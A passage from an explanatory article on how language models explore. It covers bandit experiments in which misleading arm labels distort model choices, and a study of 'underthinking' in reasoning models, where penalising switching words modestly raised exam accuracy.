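| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Confidence rule | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

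Qwen3 explored about as well as the confidence rule when the labels were random codes. With rank labels, it immediately chose the arm called "Highest" and mostly kept choosing it, even when that arm's reward was only 25. Trying each arm once would have revealed the mistake, because each arm's reward was fixed.

Gemini was much less sensitive to the labels, except when the task was to recommend clothes. In that task, the labels were types of clothing, and the prompt described the user's preferences and the climate. Misleading labels raised Gemini's regret to 0.56. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on such associations as tasks become more complex. They ran each condition only ten times, and none of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

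The models also explored much more when the payoffs were negative, apparently because they treated a negative payoff as a sign that something better was available. Subtracting 100 from every payoff turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75, but the gaps between the arms stay the same, and so does the regret of any sequence of choices. Restating rewards as losses, which is harmless in bandit theory, may therefore change how a language model explores.

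Austin and colleagues also warned the models that labels might be misleading and told them to explore. Together, these instructions made the models try more arms. The instructions usually lowered regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when the labels were helpful, so they did not help the models judge when to trust a label.

Language models differ in the errors they make. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, models could pay to reveal information before deciding. Some decided without revealing anything, while others paid heavily to reveal entire rows or columns. Showing them examples reduced these extremes in some cases. This is not a bandit task, but it also involves deciding how much to spend on information.

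### Changing approach in the middle of a problem

Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often switch approaches along the way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, introduced the term "underthinking" for giving up a promising approach too early. They mainly studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as correct ones and were about three times as long.

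This correlation does not show that changing approach causes errors. Harder problems lead to both more changes and more wrong answers, and *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that hasty changes become more common as problems get harder. A model can also stop once it finds the solution, but may keep trying other approaches if it is stuck.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking whether the abandoned approaches could have worked. They showed two other language models each approach and the correct answer, and counted the approach as correct if either model was fully confident that it led to that answer. More than 70 per cent of wrong answers contained at least one abandoned approach that they counted as correct.

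That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In a validation test, the method wrongly accepted about 18 per cent of incorrect approaches. If these mistakes are independent, an answer with six incorrect approaches has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one that the method accepts. Long answers with many changes of approach would therefore appear to contain good ideas even if they had none.

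### What happened when researchers penalised the changes

The penalty experiment is stronger evidence because the same models answered the same questions with and without the penalty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that signal a new approach, such as "alternatively", during the first 600 tokens of each approach. The penalty they used cut the odds of such a word by a factor of about 20, so a probability of 10 per cent became about 0.6 per cent.

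| Model | Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Reduction in switching words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% | 65% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hardest problems in MATH500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 55% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 59% |

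Accuracy rose in every row, so the penalty probably helped these models, but most of the gains were small. The 2024 examination has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain, 5.8 percentage points, is equivalent to fewer than two problems. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each problem, which makes the averages less noisy but does not broaden the set of problems.

Larger reductions in switching words also did not consistently bring larger gains. QwQ improved most on the test where these words fell by only 14 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 used 59 per cent fewer and gained one point. The models and tests differ in other ways, but this pattern makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to fewer changes of approach. The penalty acts on words, and a model can change its approach without using them or write "alternatively" and continue with the same approach.

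Wang and colleagues also told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8 to 72.4 per cent. In the same instructions they asked for brief answers, which may have discouraged the long work needed to finish an idea, so the test did not isolate the effect of persistence.

In preliminary tests on 60 older examination problems, extending a mild penalty from 300 to 600 tokens raised QwQ's accuracy from 35.2 to 39.8 per cent, but extending it to 700 tokens lowered accuracy to 37.1 per cent. *SmartSwitch* likewise treats changing approach as useful in itself and harmful only when hasty and frequent.

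### Why a line of reasoning is not an arm

A language model abandoning a line of reasoning differs from a learner switching arms in a bandit problem in several ways. The bandit learner receives a loss after every round, but the model's solution has no score until it gives its answer. The model also generates its approaches as it goes instead of choosing from a fixed list. Its earlier work stays in the text, so it can return to an abandoned approach and continue from where it stopped. Each problem ends with a single answer, so there is no total loss over many rounds to compare with the best arm's.

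Wang and colleagues' penalty also differs from a switching cost. It makes a change less likely, but the accuracy figures deduct nothing for the changes that still occur. The T^(2/3) lower bound and the guarantees for blocking therefore do not apply to these models.

The comparison does support a more limited point, that a brief trial can make a good approach look useless if it produces results only after sustained work, much as one round of cooperation looks bad against tit-for-tat. Discouraging changes for the first 600 tokens resembles blocking because it gives each approach time to produce something. But the formula for the best block length requires a number of arms, a horizon and a cost per switch, none of which exists here, so Wang and colleagues had to choose their setting by searching over 25 combinations of strength and duration.
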